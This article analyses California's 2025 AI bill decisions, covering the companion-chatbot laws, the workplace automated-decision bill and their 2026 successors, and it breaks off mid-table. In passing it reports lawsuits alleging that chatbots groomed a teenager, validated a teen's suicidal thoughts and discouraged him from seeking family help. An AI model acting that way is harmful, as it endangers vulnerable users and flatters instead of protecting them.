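# Newsom's October 2025 decisions on California AI bills: SB 243, AB 316, AB 853, SB 7 and AB 1064

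## The bills on the governor's desk after SB 53

On October 13, 2025, Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, decided the last of the artificial intelligence (AI) bills that the legislature had sent him that year. He signed Senate Bill (SB) 243, on companion chatbots (AI systems that simulate a sustained humanlike relationship with the user); Assembly Bill (AB) 316, which limits the defenses available to defendants sued over harm by AI; and AB 853, on provenance data, the information in a file that records where it came from and whether AI made or altered it. He vetoed SB 7, on employers' use of automated decision systems (ADS, software that makes or helps make decisions about workers), and AB 1064, which would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots. In September 2026 Newsom signed new laws on the subjects of both vetoed bills, so the vetoes no longer reflect the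 state's position.

On September 29, two weeks before these decisions, Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's law on frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. According to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), the law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on their websites describing how they have incorporated national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. It also creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers who disclose significant risks, and lets the attorney general enforce a civil penalty. Newsom had vetoed its predecessor, Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024.

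The other five bills were already on Newsom's desk when he signed SB 53. AB 316 had arrived on September 16, and AB 853, the last of the five, had arrived on September 24.

### Signature, veto and override

A California bill must pass both houses in the same wording. If the second house amends it, the first house votes on whether to accept the changes, and the bill then goes to the governor. Article IV, section 10 of the state constitution, which Justia's *California Constitution* reproduces, lets the governor sign the bill or return it "with any objections" to the house where it began. That house must enter the objections in its journal and reconsider the bill. If two-thirds of the members of each house then vote for it, the bill becomes law over the veto.

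Newsom had until October 13, 2025, to act on the bills. The legislative session ended on September 13, which gave him one month, according to the nonprofit news site CalMatters (2025). A calendar that the California State Senate (2024) drew up a year earlier lists the deadline as October 12, which was based on the session ending on September 12.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 of the 40 senators and 54 of the 80 Assembly members. AB 1064 had passed that threshold in both houses, with 60 Assembly members and 31 senators backing its final version. SB 7 had cleared it by one vote in the Senate but fallen nine short in the Assembly. These totals counted for little, though, because it is much easier for legislators to vote for a bill than to vote against a governor of their own party. According to LegiScan's *CA SB11*, the Senate approved the final text of SB 11, a bill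 on digital replicas of real people, by 37–0, and Newsom's veto still stood.

Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* (2025) explains that legislators can satisfy their duty to reconsider a vetoed bill by placing the veto on the daily agenda, without holding an override vote. A joint rule quoted by the California Globe allows 60 days for reconsideration, not counting days of joint recess. The Assembly struck AB 1064 from its agenda on January 22, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1064*, and the Senate struck SB 7 and SB 11 from its agenda on March 2.

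When the governor vetoes a bill, he returns it to the legislature with a message explaining why. He can also issue a message when he signs a bill, but the constitution does not mention signing messages, and they are not binding. According to Micheli (2025), in *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages*, governors use them to state their intent, direct an agency to do something, or ask for follow-up legislation, and agencies and legislators generally go along. Newsom wrote 24 for the 2025 session, including one for SB 53 and one for AB 853, but none for SB 243 or AB 316. His reasons for signing those last two bills therefore have to come from press statements, which are weaker evidence than his veto messages.

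### The five decisions

The votes below are each house's last vote on each bill. They come from the legislative histories in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, *CA AB316*, *CA AB853* and *CA SB7*, and from Plural Policy's *AB 1064*.

| Bill | Author | Subject | Decision | Assembly | Senate | Effective date as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Sen. Steve Padilla | Companion chatbots | Signed | 59–1 | 33–3 | January 1, 2026; annual reports from July 1, 2027 |
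| AB 316 | Asm. Maggy Krell | Liability defenses | Signed | 78–0 | 38–0 | January 1, 2026 |
| AB 853 | Asm. Buffy Wicks | Provenance data | Signed | 60–4 | 30–6 | In stages: August 2, 2026; January 1, 2027; January 1, 2028 |
| SB 7 | Sen. Jerry McNerney | ADS at work | Vetoed | 45–17 | 28–9 | None |
| AB 1064 | Asm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | Children's access to companion chatbots | Vetoed | 60–8 | 31–6 | None |

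All five bills had Democratic authors. The two bills Newsom vetoed drew the most no votes, but few members voted against AB 1064, and about as many voted for it as for AB 853.

SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, although published summaries conflict on the date. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 243* reproduces in full, sets a later date of July 1, 2027 only for the annual reports that operators, the businesses offering the chatbots, must send to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. It sets no start date for the other duties, so they fall under the ordinary rule for new statutes, which the California State Assembly's calendar puts at January 1, 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives the same date. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group,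 gives July 1, 2027 as the law's effective date. This looks like a slip, and it could lead readers to think that chatbot companies had another year and a half before any of the law applied to them.

AB 853 has three stages, according to Williams and Tobin-Miyaji. It first delays the start of an earlier transparency law, then covers online platforms, and later covers makers of recording devices.

### What happened on October 13

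Newsom's office put out two announcements that day. One, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025), listed sixteen bills. Seven were newly signed, including SB 243, AB 316 and AB 853. Newsom had signed the other nine earlier, including SB 53. AB 1064 is not in the release.

Newsom's veto of AB 1064 appeared in the second announcement, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 10.13.25* (2025), a bare list of more than a hundred signed bills followed by 49 vetoes. The vetoed bills also included SB 7, SB 11 and SB 771. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary For 10/13/2025* (2025) confirms the date of the AB 1064 veto.

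Newsom signed SB 243 before vetoing AB 1064 the same day. In his AB 1064 veto message, as Williams and Tobin-Miyaji summarize it, he pointed to SB 243 as the better way to address the harms that chatbots pose to children. His message on SB 11, in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), also lists SB 243 among the bills he had signed that year. The legislative histories don't record the times of the signature and the veto, or show whether Newsom had already decided on the veto when his office announced the signature. Someone who read only that announcement would have learned that the governor had acted on chatbots and children, but not that he was rejecting the stricter of the two bills on the subject.

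### The other technology bills

Several smaller laws came out of the same session. Newsom signed AB 489 and SB 524 before October 13 and the other three on the day. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji describe them as follows:

- AB 489 bars AI products from using terms that imply a licensed health professional is giving the answers.
- AB 621 widens liability for sexually explicit deepfakes and makes clear that a minor cannot consent to one.
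- AB 1043 has devices and app stores ask for a user's age and pass an age bracket on to apps, starting in 2027.
- AB 56 requires social media platforms to show a mental-health warning label, also starting in 2027.
- SB 524 requires police to disclose when AI wrote any part of a report, and to keep the AI's first draft.

SB 771 would have made social media platforms liable when their algorithms relayed content that violated California's civil rights laws, with fines that Williams and Tobin-Miyaji put at up to $1 million. The technology industry threatened to sue, citing the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal provision that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Newsom vetoed the bill, calling it "premature" and writing that the state should first find out whether its existing civil rights laws cover violations that happen through algorithms. He did not address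 either of the industry's arguments in his veto message.

Newsom vetoed AB 93 before October 13. The bill would have required data centers, which use water for cooling, to disclose their expected water use when applying for a business license and to report their use again when renewing it. Newsom wrote that he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements" on the sector "without understanding the full impact on businesses and the consumers of their technology." The water reports would not have provided the information he said he lacked, about the costs to business.

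### Lobbying, and the governor's stated aim

Wong (2025) reported in the *Los Angeles Times* article *State Yields on AI Laws* that California's technology companies had threatened that year to leave the state unless politicians dropped restrictive AI rules. Activists told Wong that the threat appeared to have worked, because some politicians had weakened or scrapped protections against the biggest risks. The industry group TechNet also bought social media ads urging the public to ask for a veto of AB 1064.

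That is the losing side's reading, and the record across the package is more mixed. *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* (Mithani, 2025), published by Tech Policy Press, covers the supporters and opponents of many of the bills. The clearest example of lobbying changing a bill is SB 57, which began as a measure to protect consumers from higher electricity rates caused by data centers. After what Mithani calls aggressive lobbying by the Data Center Coalition and other technology groups, legislators reduced the bill to a study before it reached Newsom, who signed it.

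Technology companies got the outcome they wanted on some bills but not others. They opposed SB 771, which civil rights groups, including many Jewish organizations, supported. The Data Center Coalition opposed AB 93, which environmental groups supported, and argued that the reports it required could expose trade secrets. Newsom vetoed both bills. But he signed AB 566, which makes browsers offer a single setting to opt out of the sale of personal data, over the objections of technology and digital advertising groups. He also signed AB 1043, the age-bracket law, which Google and Meta supported, so signing it did not put him at odds with two of the largest companies in the state.

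So industry opposition did not guarantee a veto, and the positions of supporters and opponents cannot establish why Newsom decided as he did. In September, before most of the decisions, CalMatters asked whether he might veto more bills to look moderate as he turned toward national politics. The year before, he had vetoed about 18 percent of the nearly 1,000 bills passed in the session's final days, already more than his historical average. This was a reporter's question, not a finding, but it suggests that the threat to leave California was not the only pressure on him.

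Newsom presented safety and industry leadership as compatible. He had said of SB 53 that California could protect its communities while its AI industry continued to thrive, and that the law "strikes that balance." In a release on October 13, he put more weight on children. He said the state could continue to lead in AI but had to do so responsibly, and added, "Our children's safety is not for sale." His wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, said in the same release that the new laws showed "we can have both at once."

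According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), Newsom's decisions that week underscored the tension between protecting minors and encouraging AI innovation. His office saw the two goals as compatible. The press releases do not help much in choosing between these views, because a release about signed bills need not mention what the governor gave up. The two chatbot bills are a better test because both aimed to protect children from the same kind of product, and he signed only one.

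## Companion chatbots: SB 243 signed, AB 1064 vetoed

Lawsuits over the deaths of two teenagers featured in the debate on both chatbot bills. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot character. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* alleges that the chatbot groomed him. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025. *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. Raine was using a general-purpose assistant, which a law limited to apps sold as companions would not have covered. Also in 2025, a leaked copy of Meta's chatbot rules showed that the company had allowed "sensual" conversations with children (CalMatters, 2025).

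### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of how the company markets it. The enacted text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) covers any AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses," can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

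The law exempts bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical assistance. It also exempts video-game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Stand-alone voice assistants are exempt if they do not sustain a relationship with the user or tend to stir emotions.

Some duties protect every user. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. A chatbot may not engage with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must also publish details of the protocol and warn users that companion chatbots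 may not suit some minors.

Three more duties apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor. It must tell the minor that they are talking to AI, and at least every three hours of continuing use it must remind them of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content, but this duty covers only visual material and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct, so it may not cover an erotic text conversation. SB 243 doesn't require operators to find out how old their users are, and an operator that doesn't know a user is a minor has none of these three duties toward that user.

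Each year, operators must report to the Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The reports cannot contain personal information, and the office must publish data from them. The referral counts will be hard to interpret because a high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the operator's software is quick to detect it.

SB 243 creates a private right of action. A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law sets no civil penalty for public prosecutors to collect. It leaves claims under other laws intact, and AB 316 limits one defense that chatbot companies might raise against those claims.

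### What AB 1064 would have required

The final text of AB 1064, in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), defined a companion chatbot as one that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship by doing all three of the following: retaining information from earlier sessions to personalize the interaction, asking unprompted emotion-based questions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. The bill exempted customer service bots, tools designed and marketed solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and internal business systems.

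An operator could not make such a chatbot available to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal ideation, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering mental health therapy without a licensed or credentialed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or an appropriate adult
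- encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- optimizing engagement in a way that overrides the safeguards against the other five

This test was demanding because the bill did not define foreseeability, set a tolerable failure rate or protect an operator that had tested its product thoroughly. The bill's findings also stated that safety measures become less effective in long conversations, and a company that knew this would have had trouble arguing that it could not foresee a failure.

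Until January 1, 2027, the ban would have applied only where the operator actually knew the user was a child. After that date, the operator would have had to reasonably determine that the user was not a child. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation. A child who suffered actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, could have sued for actual and punitive damages.

Amendments on September 5 narrowed the bill by removing a restriction on training AI with children's information, dropping whistleblower protections and limiting the prohibition to companion chatbots, according to the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025).

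### One conversation under both texts

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a general-purpose chatbot about self-harm. The chatbot remembers past conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and discusses personal matters, so it meets both bills' definitions of a companion chatbot.

SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol in place for preventing self-harm content, and a user of any age who expresses suicidal thoughts should get a referral to a crisis service. If the operator knows the user is a minor, the law adds only the AI disclosure, break reminders and measures on sexual content. If the chatbot gives the referral and then encourages self-harm, it isn't clear that the operator has broken the law, because the statute does not state that the protocol must succeed.

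AB 1064 would have applied earlier, when the operator let the teenager use the product. If the operator knew the user's age and could have foreseen the chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm, offering it would have been a violation even if this conversation went well. But AB 1064 did not require a crisis referral, so a chatbot that passed its test could have changed the subject instead of making one.

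SB 243 prescribed procedures, while AB 1064 made children's access depend on the product's behavior, and each covered something the other left out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) called AB 1064 a complementary bill. Lima-Strong's *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (2025) reports that the two bills' authors had supported each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both.

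### The veto message

Newsom began his veto message for AB 1064 by agreeing with the bill's aim (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto*, 2025). He wrote that some reported interactions with chatbots had been dangerous and that society had a responsibility to address them. He then presented SB 243 as the state's response, listing its crisis protocols, reporting requirements and protections for minors.

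Newsom objected to the breadth of AB 1064, which he feared "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI tools. He argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely, which includes understanding how it works and checking its output for bias and misinformation. Keeping them away from the tools, he said, would not prepare them for a future in which AI is everywhere. He promised to work with legislators on a 2026 bill that would build on SB 243 and let young people use AI safely.

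Newsom's veto message makes SB 243 look like a fuller substitute for AB 1064 than it was. He wrote that operators would have to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material, but the statute requires only reasonable measures against the two kinds of content described above. SB 243 also has no rules on disordered eating, drugs, unsupervised therapy or flattery. His argument about AI literacy is reasonable for chatbots in general but weaker for the products AB 1064 defined, because a student can learn to check an answer for bias without a chatbot that asks how they are feeling.

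### Would AB 1064 have been a ban?

The industry coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members and allies included TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, mainly argued that AB 1064 could result in a ban. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) argued that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot might cover "effectively all chatbots," because most retain context and will discuss personal matters, and the bill did not define an "emotion-based" question. Even a bot that checked whether a user needed anything might qualify.

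According to the California Legislature's summary of its objections, the coalition also argued that a general-purpose model could not meet the test. Weight-loss tips that help one child could encourage another's eating disorder, and the model might have no way of knowing about the disorder. The clause on validation was also a problem, because a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real probably shouldn't get the most accurate answer. The coalition argued that companies facing high penalties and private lawsuits would therefore shut out minors, who would lose tutors and translation tools as well as companions.

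Parts of the coalition's letter did not apply to the final bill. The coalition objected to rules on "developers" and on products "intended to be used" by children, but neither phrase appears in the final text. It also gave the example of a technical-support bot, which the bill explicitly exempted. It estimated that the state could lose $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in tax revenue in the worst case. That estimate assumed the bill would keep most practical uses of AI out of California, but the bill restricted only one kind of chatbot for minors. The coalition's constitutional objection was more serious. It cited the Supreme Court's decision against California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and argued that AB 1064 would violate young people's right to receive information. Newsom did not mention that argument in his veto message.

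The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and its sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, saw the bill as targeting a specific danger. Bauer-Kahan argued that companion chatbots could foster deep attachments, manipulate children's behavior and blur the line between what is real and what isn't. Common Sense Media wrote that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions and that about a third of users reported negative experiences. The sponsors' fact sheet, *LEAD for Kids Act*, described the bill as restricting companion chatbots that lacked safeguards for minors. Supporters did not deny that the bill covered general-purpose products, and the legislature's analysis stated that its definition of companion chatbots included the version of ChatGPT at issue in the Raine case.

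Supporters had the better reading of the bill on one point. It covered only chatbots that did all three things in its definition, so an operator could have offered minors a version that didn't remember past sessions, or one that never asked unsolicited emotional questions. Either version could still have helped with algebra or Spanish. But CCIA's complaint is strong for chatbots that kept all three features, because no developer of a large language model could easily show that six kinds of bad output were unforeseeable. Newsom's fear was most plausible for companion chatbots. For other AI tools, it depended on companies choosing to exclude teenagers rather than build a plainer product for them.

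### Reactions to the two decisions

Two child-safety groups, Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project, withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before the final votes because they thought negotiations had weakened it, Lima-Strong reported. One group objected to the new exemptions for video games and smart speakers. Two people cited by Lima-Strong's outlet said Newsom's office had consulted on those last amendments. CCIA had first opposed the bill but came to support it, saying the amended version would make children safer without "an overbroad ban on AI products," CalMatters reported.

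James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, dismissed SB 243 as "basically a Nothing Burger" before he knew what Newsom would do with AB 1064, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. He later blamed the technology lobby for the veto. Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed" that Newsom had sided with Big Tech over bereaved families. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, had also backed her bill. Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, called its safeguards the "bedrock for further regulation," and Tom Pickett, chief executive of the mental health company Headspace, told Axios that the law struck a "reasonable balance."

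The advocacy group Tech Oversight California estimated that the technology industry spent at least $2.5 million lobbying against California's AI bills in the first six months of the session, Fortune (2025) reported. The companies and their coalitions wanted different things. TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, opposed both chatbot bills to the end. Newsom signed SB 243 over TechNet's objections, and TechNet thanked him for vetoing AB 1064.

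### From the ballot to Adam's Law

Common Sense Media planned to revive its bill in 2026 and also prepared a ballot initiative, while OpenAI prepared a rival one. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new bans on the AI systems that children could use. Under both initiatives, the one with more yes votes would prevail. On January 9, 2026, the two organizations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) said would require age assurance and prohibit advertising targeted at children. The alliance was surprising because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* pointed out.

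Two other advocacy groups, Tech Oversight California and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, argued that the measure would shield companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. In March, EPIC (2026) joined a coalition letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the measure, on the grounds that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. By then at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations.

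Meanwhile, the legislature was working on its own bill. Padilla, who wrote SB 243, introduced SB 1119 on February 17, and Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, joined as an author along with Buffy Wicks. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) also lists a Republican sponsor, Kate Sanchez, who had voted against AB 1064 in its early stages before supporting the final version. Wicks carried a similar bill, AB 2023. An industry group said that bill would burden startups, and the Children's Advocacy Institute said it did too little for children, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2023*.

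SB 1119 passed the Assembly 64–4 and the Senate 39–0, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, called the law "a serious and much needed step forward" in the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reported that Maria Raine attended the signing with a photograph of her son.

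### AB 1064 and Adam's Law compared

The table follows the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). For each chatbot behavior in the table, AB 1064 would have kept children from products foreseeably capable of it, while SB 1119 generally requires reasonable measures to prevent it.

| Clause | AB 1064, vetoed in 2025 | SB 1119, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Three relationship-building behaviors, all necessary | SB 243's broader definition, based on capability |
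| Age | Actual knowledge at first; from 2027, a reasonable determination that the user is not a child | Determine every user's age, or give everyone the children's protections |
| Self-harm, drugs, disordered eating | Encouraging them | Encouraging them, with clinical standards defining disordered eating |
| Harm to others | Encouraging violence, harm or illegal activity | Encouraging physical or severe emotional harm; no general clause on illegal activity |
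| Mental health | Therapy without a professional's direct supervision | Diagnosis or treatment, except by federally regulated medical devices |
| Seeking help | Discouraging it | Discouraging it |
| Sexual content | Erotic or sexually explicit interactions | Obscene matter, sexual abuse material, sexual deepfakes; also simulated romantic interest |
| Flattery | Validation ahead of accuracy or safety | Excessive praise out of proportion to the context |
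| Engagement | Optimizing it at the expense of safeguards | Discouraging breaks; default limits of one hour per session and two per day |
| Public penalties | $25,000 per violation | Per affected child, up to $5,000 if negligent and $15,000 if intentional |
| Private suits | Actual and punitive damages for actual harm | Actual damages for actual harm, with minimum thresholds; no mention of punitive damages |

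SB 1119 covers more kinds of behavior than AB 1064 did but holds operators to a less strict standard. Foreseeability now matters before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, when the operator must assess the foreseeable risks to children and reasonably mitigate them. A remaining risk does not automatically bar children from the product. The new clause on flattery does not require a chatbot to put accuracy first, so it avoids the Santa Claus problem CCIA raised.

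Other provisions have no counterpart in AB 1064. Memory of past conversations and push notifications are off by default for children, and only a parent can change those settings. Without memory, a chatbot resembles the plainer product that operators could have offered minors under AB 1064. If the 15-year-old in the earlier example appeared to be in imminent danger, the operator would have to notify a parent with a linked account or give the teenager a direct way to reach a crisis line. Operators must also undergo independent audits. The first is due by January 1, 2029, for chatbots already on the market, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

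Companies can still choose to exclude minors. Eichen and Leong explain that those that do must check ages and publish how they do it, but are exempt from most of the other duties. Newsom's new law could therefore still lead to minors being excluded, as he feared AB 1064 would, but it gives companies a more achievable way to keep serving teenagers.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties start on July 1. On its face, the first section deletes SB 243's three duties toward known minors on January 1, leaving six months in which neither statute requires break reminders for minors or measures against sexually explicit content. SB 243's crisis protocol continues to apply to users of all ages. SB 243 entitles anyone injured by a breach of those three duties to at least $1,000 per violation, but a child suing under the replacement rules will have to prove actual harm and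 can recover only the cost of that harm.

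## Automated decisions at work: the veto of SB 7

SB 7 dealt with software that employers use to manage people. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, called it the No Robo Bosses Act, and the state's main union federation, the California Federation of Labor Unions, sponsored it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 7* (2025) reports that employers were using such software for tasks ranging from choosing applicants to setting pay, which raised major concerns about transparency and fairness. In a press release from his office when the bill passed in September 2025, McNerney argued that it would not ban such software at work, only stop employers from letting it fire or discipline people without human oversight.

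### Coverage, notices and prohibited uses

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) defined an automated decision system (ADS) broadly, as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, that produces a score, recommendation or other simplified output. The output had to assist or replace human judgment and materially affect people. A program that only recommended whom to fire would have counted, even if a manager made the decision. Spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases would not have counted.

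SB 7 would have protected independent contractors as well as employees. It would have applied to public employers, from state agencies to school districts, and had no exemption for small businesses. A union contract could have waived the bill's requirements, but only if the waiver was explicit and the contract itself protected workers from algorithmic management.

Employers would have had to send a written notice to every worker whom an ADS would foreseeably and directly affect. The notice was due at least 30 days before a new system went live, or by April 1, 2026, for systems already in use. New workers had to get it within 30 days of being hired. It had to state:

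- which kinds of decisions the system could affect
- what data it used and where the data came from
- any parameters known to have a disproportionate effect on the output
- who created the system
- any quota it set or measured, and the possible penalty for missing it
- the worker's right to see and correct the data, and the ban on retaliation

These decisions included pay, schedules, evaluations, promotions, assignments and training. For hiring, the employer only had to tell applicants that it used an ADS, and could do so in an automatic reply or the job posting. The notice to workers had to describe their right to correct their data, but no other clause of the final bill gave them that right. The requirement looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

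Employers would also have had to keep an up-to-date list of "all ADS currently in use." Read literally, this requirement went beyond systems that affect workers, so a bank would have had to list the software that scores its loan applicants. The bill didn't give anyone a right to see the list.

SB 7 would have banned some uses of an ADS outright. Employers could not have used one to violate labor, safety or civil rights law, or to infer a protected status such as a worker's religion or disability. They also could not have used one to identify, profile or punish workers for exercising their legal rights, or to predict which workers would exercise them, which would have ruled out software that predicts who is likely to join a union.

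The Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's wage laws, would also have enforced SB 7. Public prosecutors could have sued. In court, they could have sought an injunction, punitive damages and attorney's fees in addition to the civil penalty, which would have been $500. The final bill had no private right of action.

### A driver with low ratings

The bill's strictest rules covered discipline, termination and "deactivation," which is when an app cuts off a worker's access to jobs. Suppose a delivery app uses software to turn customer ratings into a score, and deactivates a driver, an independent contractor, whose score has fallen too low. Under SB 7 the company would have had these duties:

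1. **Before using the software,** it had to tell drivers that customer ratings fed into a score that could end their access to the app.
2. **When choosing the inputs,** it could not make customer ratings the only or primary data behind the score. It would have needed to give more weight to something else, such as completed deliveries. If it didn't, the deactivation would have been illegal however carefully a manager reviewed it.
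3. **When making the decision,** it could not rely solely on the score. If it relied primarily on the score, a human reviewer had to examine it and gather any other relevant information, such as the driver's work record or interviews with witnesses.
4. **When telling the driver,** it had to send a separate notice in plain language. This had to disclose the use of an ADS, name a person to contact and explain the driver's right to request data.
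5. **If the driver asked,** it had to hand over a copy of the past 12 months of the driver's own data that the software had primarily used, with customers' identities removed. Drivers could ask once a year.

The driver could then have complained to the Labor Commissioner, who could have ordered temporary relief during an investigation. But the bill gave the driver no right to appeal to the company, and it set no rule for what the reviewer should do if the score was wrong.

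SB 7 also left "primarily" undefined. A company could have claimed that a manager made the decision and only glanced at the score. It then would not have owed the driver the human review or the notice afterward.

### Newsom's three arguments

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that unregulated use of ADS can harm workers "in certain cases." He then made three arguments against the bill.

Newsom first objected to the notices, which he called "unfocused" and said would burden "any business using even the most innocuous tools" without addressing actual misuse. He had a point, since even software that recommends who should work on Saturday would have triggered a notice. Schedules were among the covered decisions, and the list of systems was even broader. But "any business" is an overstatement, because the bill excluded the most ordinary office software and required notices only for decisions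 that materially affect a worker. Employers could also send the notice by email. Newsom did not address the main reason for the notices, which is that workers can't complain about the misuse of a system they don't know exists.

Next he argued that the limits on how employers could use ADS were too broad, citing customer ratings as an example. He wrote that ratings can help an employer reward good workers, and that legislation should target unfair uses "rather than ban this practice altogether." He was right that the limit on ratings affected rewards as well as punishments, because it applied to every employment-related decision. A restaurant chain could not have let software award bonuses based mainly on customer reviews. But the limit was not a complete ban, because ratings could still be one of several inputs and managers could still read them. Restricting it to discipline and deactivation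 would have met most of his objection and still protected the driver.

Third, he argued that forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, would already cover part of the problem. He wanted to see how well they worked before signing a new law.

### What the agency rules covered

The privacy agency completed its rules the month before the veto. They cover businesses subject to the privacy law, mainly companies with more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue or large amounts of personal data. The rules apply to hiring, pay, promotion, suspension and termination, and protect independent contractors as well as employees. A company must notify people before using automated technology for these decisions and explain on request how it reached a result. It must also let people opt out, though in many cases it can offer an appeal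 to a human instead. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but as adopted they gave companies already using the technology until January 1, 2027, to comply with these duties.

The main limitation of these rules is that they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The duties do not apply if someone who understands the output considers it alongside other information and has the authority to change the decision. A driver deactivated automatically by the app might therefore get an appeal to a human, which SB 7 did not offer. If a manager weighed the score before deactivating the driver, the driver would get nothing under these rules, but SB 7 would still have required a notice if the manager had relied primarily on the score.

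The state's Civil Rights Council, which writes regulations under California's employment discrimination law, had also adopted rules on ADS. They took effect on October 1, 2025, twelve days before the veto, but Newsom's message did not mention them. The rules apply to employers with at least five employees and confirm that using an ADS is no defense to discrimination, even if the software only helps a person decide. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years, and whether they tested for bias can count in a discrimination case. The rules mainly protect employees and applicants. They would not help someone with unfairly low ratings unless the unfairness was connected to race, sex or another protected characteristic.

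So Newsom was right to call the bill's subject "partially covered" by the privacy rules. SB 7 would have extended coverage to public employers and smaller businesses, and added the ban on relying solely on software, the limit on ratings, and enforcement by the Labor Commissioner. It also expressly left the privacy agency's rules in force. Newsom had a reasonable case for waiting, but he did not show that the bill was redundant.

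### The second No Robo Bosses Act

Unions responded by tying the issue to Newsom's expected run for president. In February 2026, labor leaders from Nevada and other states with early Democratic primaries said he would have to be tougher on the technology industry if he wanted their support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026).

Meanwhile, McNerney's new bill, SB 947, started out stronger than the version Newsom eventually signed. In April, it would still have let workers and their representatives sue, according to an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 947*. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators first removed workers' right to sue, then replaced "worker" with "employee" and postponed the start date. The bill also lost an appeals process, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI,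 Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026).

The Assembly passed SB 947 53–14, with eight more votes in favor than SB 7 had received, and the Senate passed it 28–10. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, twenty days after signing Adam's Law on children's chatbots. SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027.

The table compares SB 7 with the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). Both define an automated decision system (ADS) the same way, ban employers from relying solely on one to discipline or fire workers, and ban inferring workers' protected status.

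| Provision | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | To affected workers and job applicants | None |
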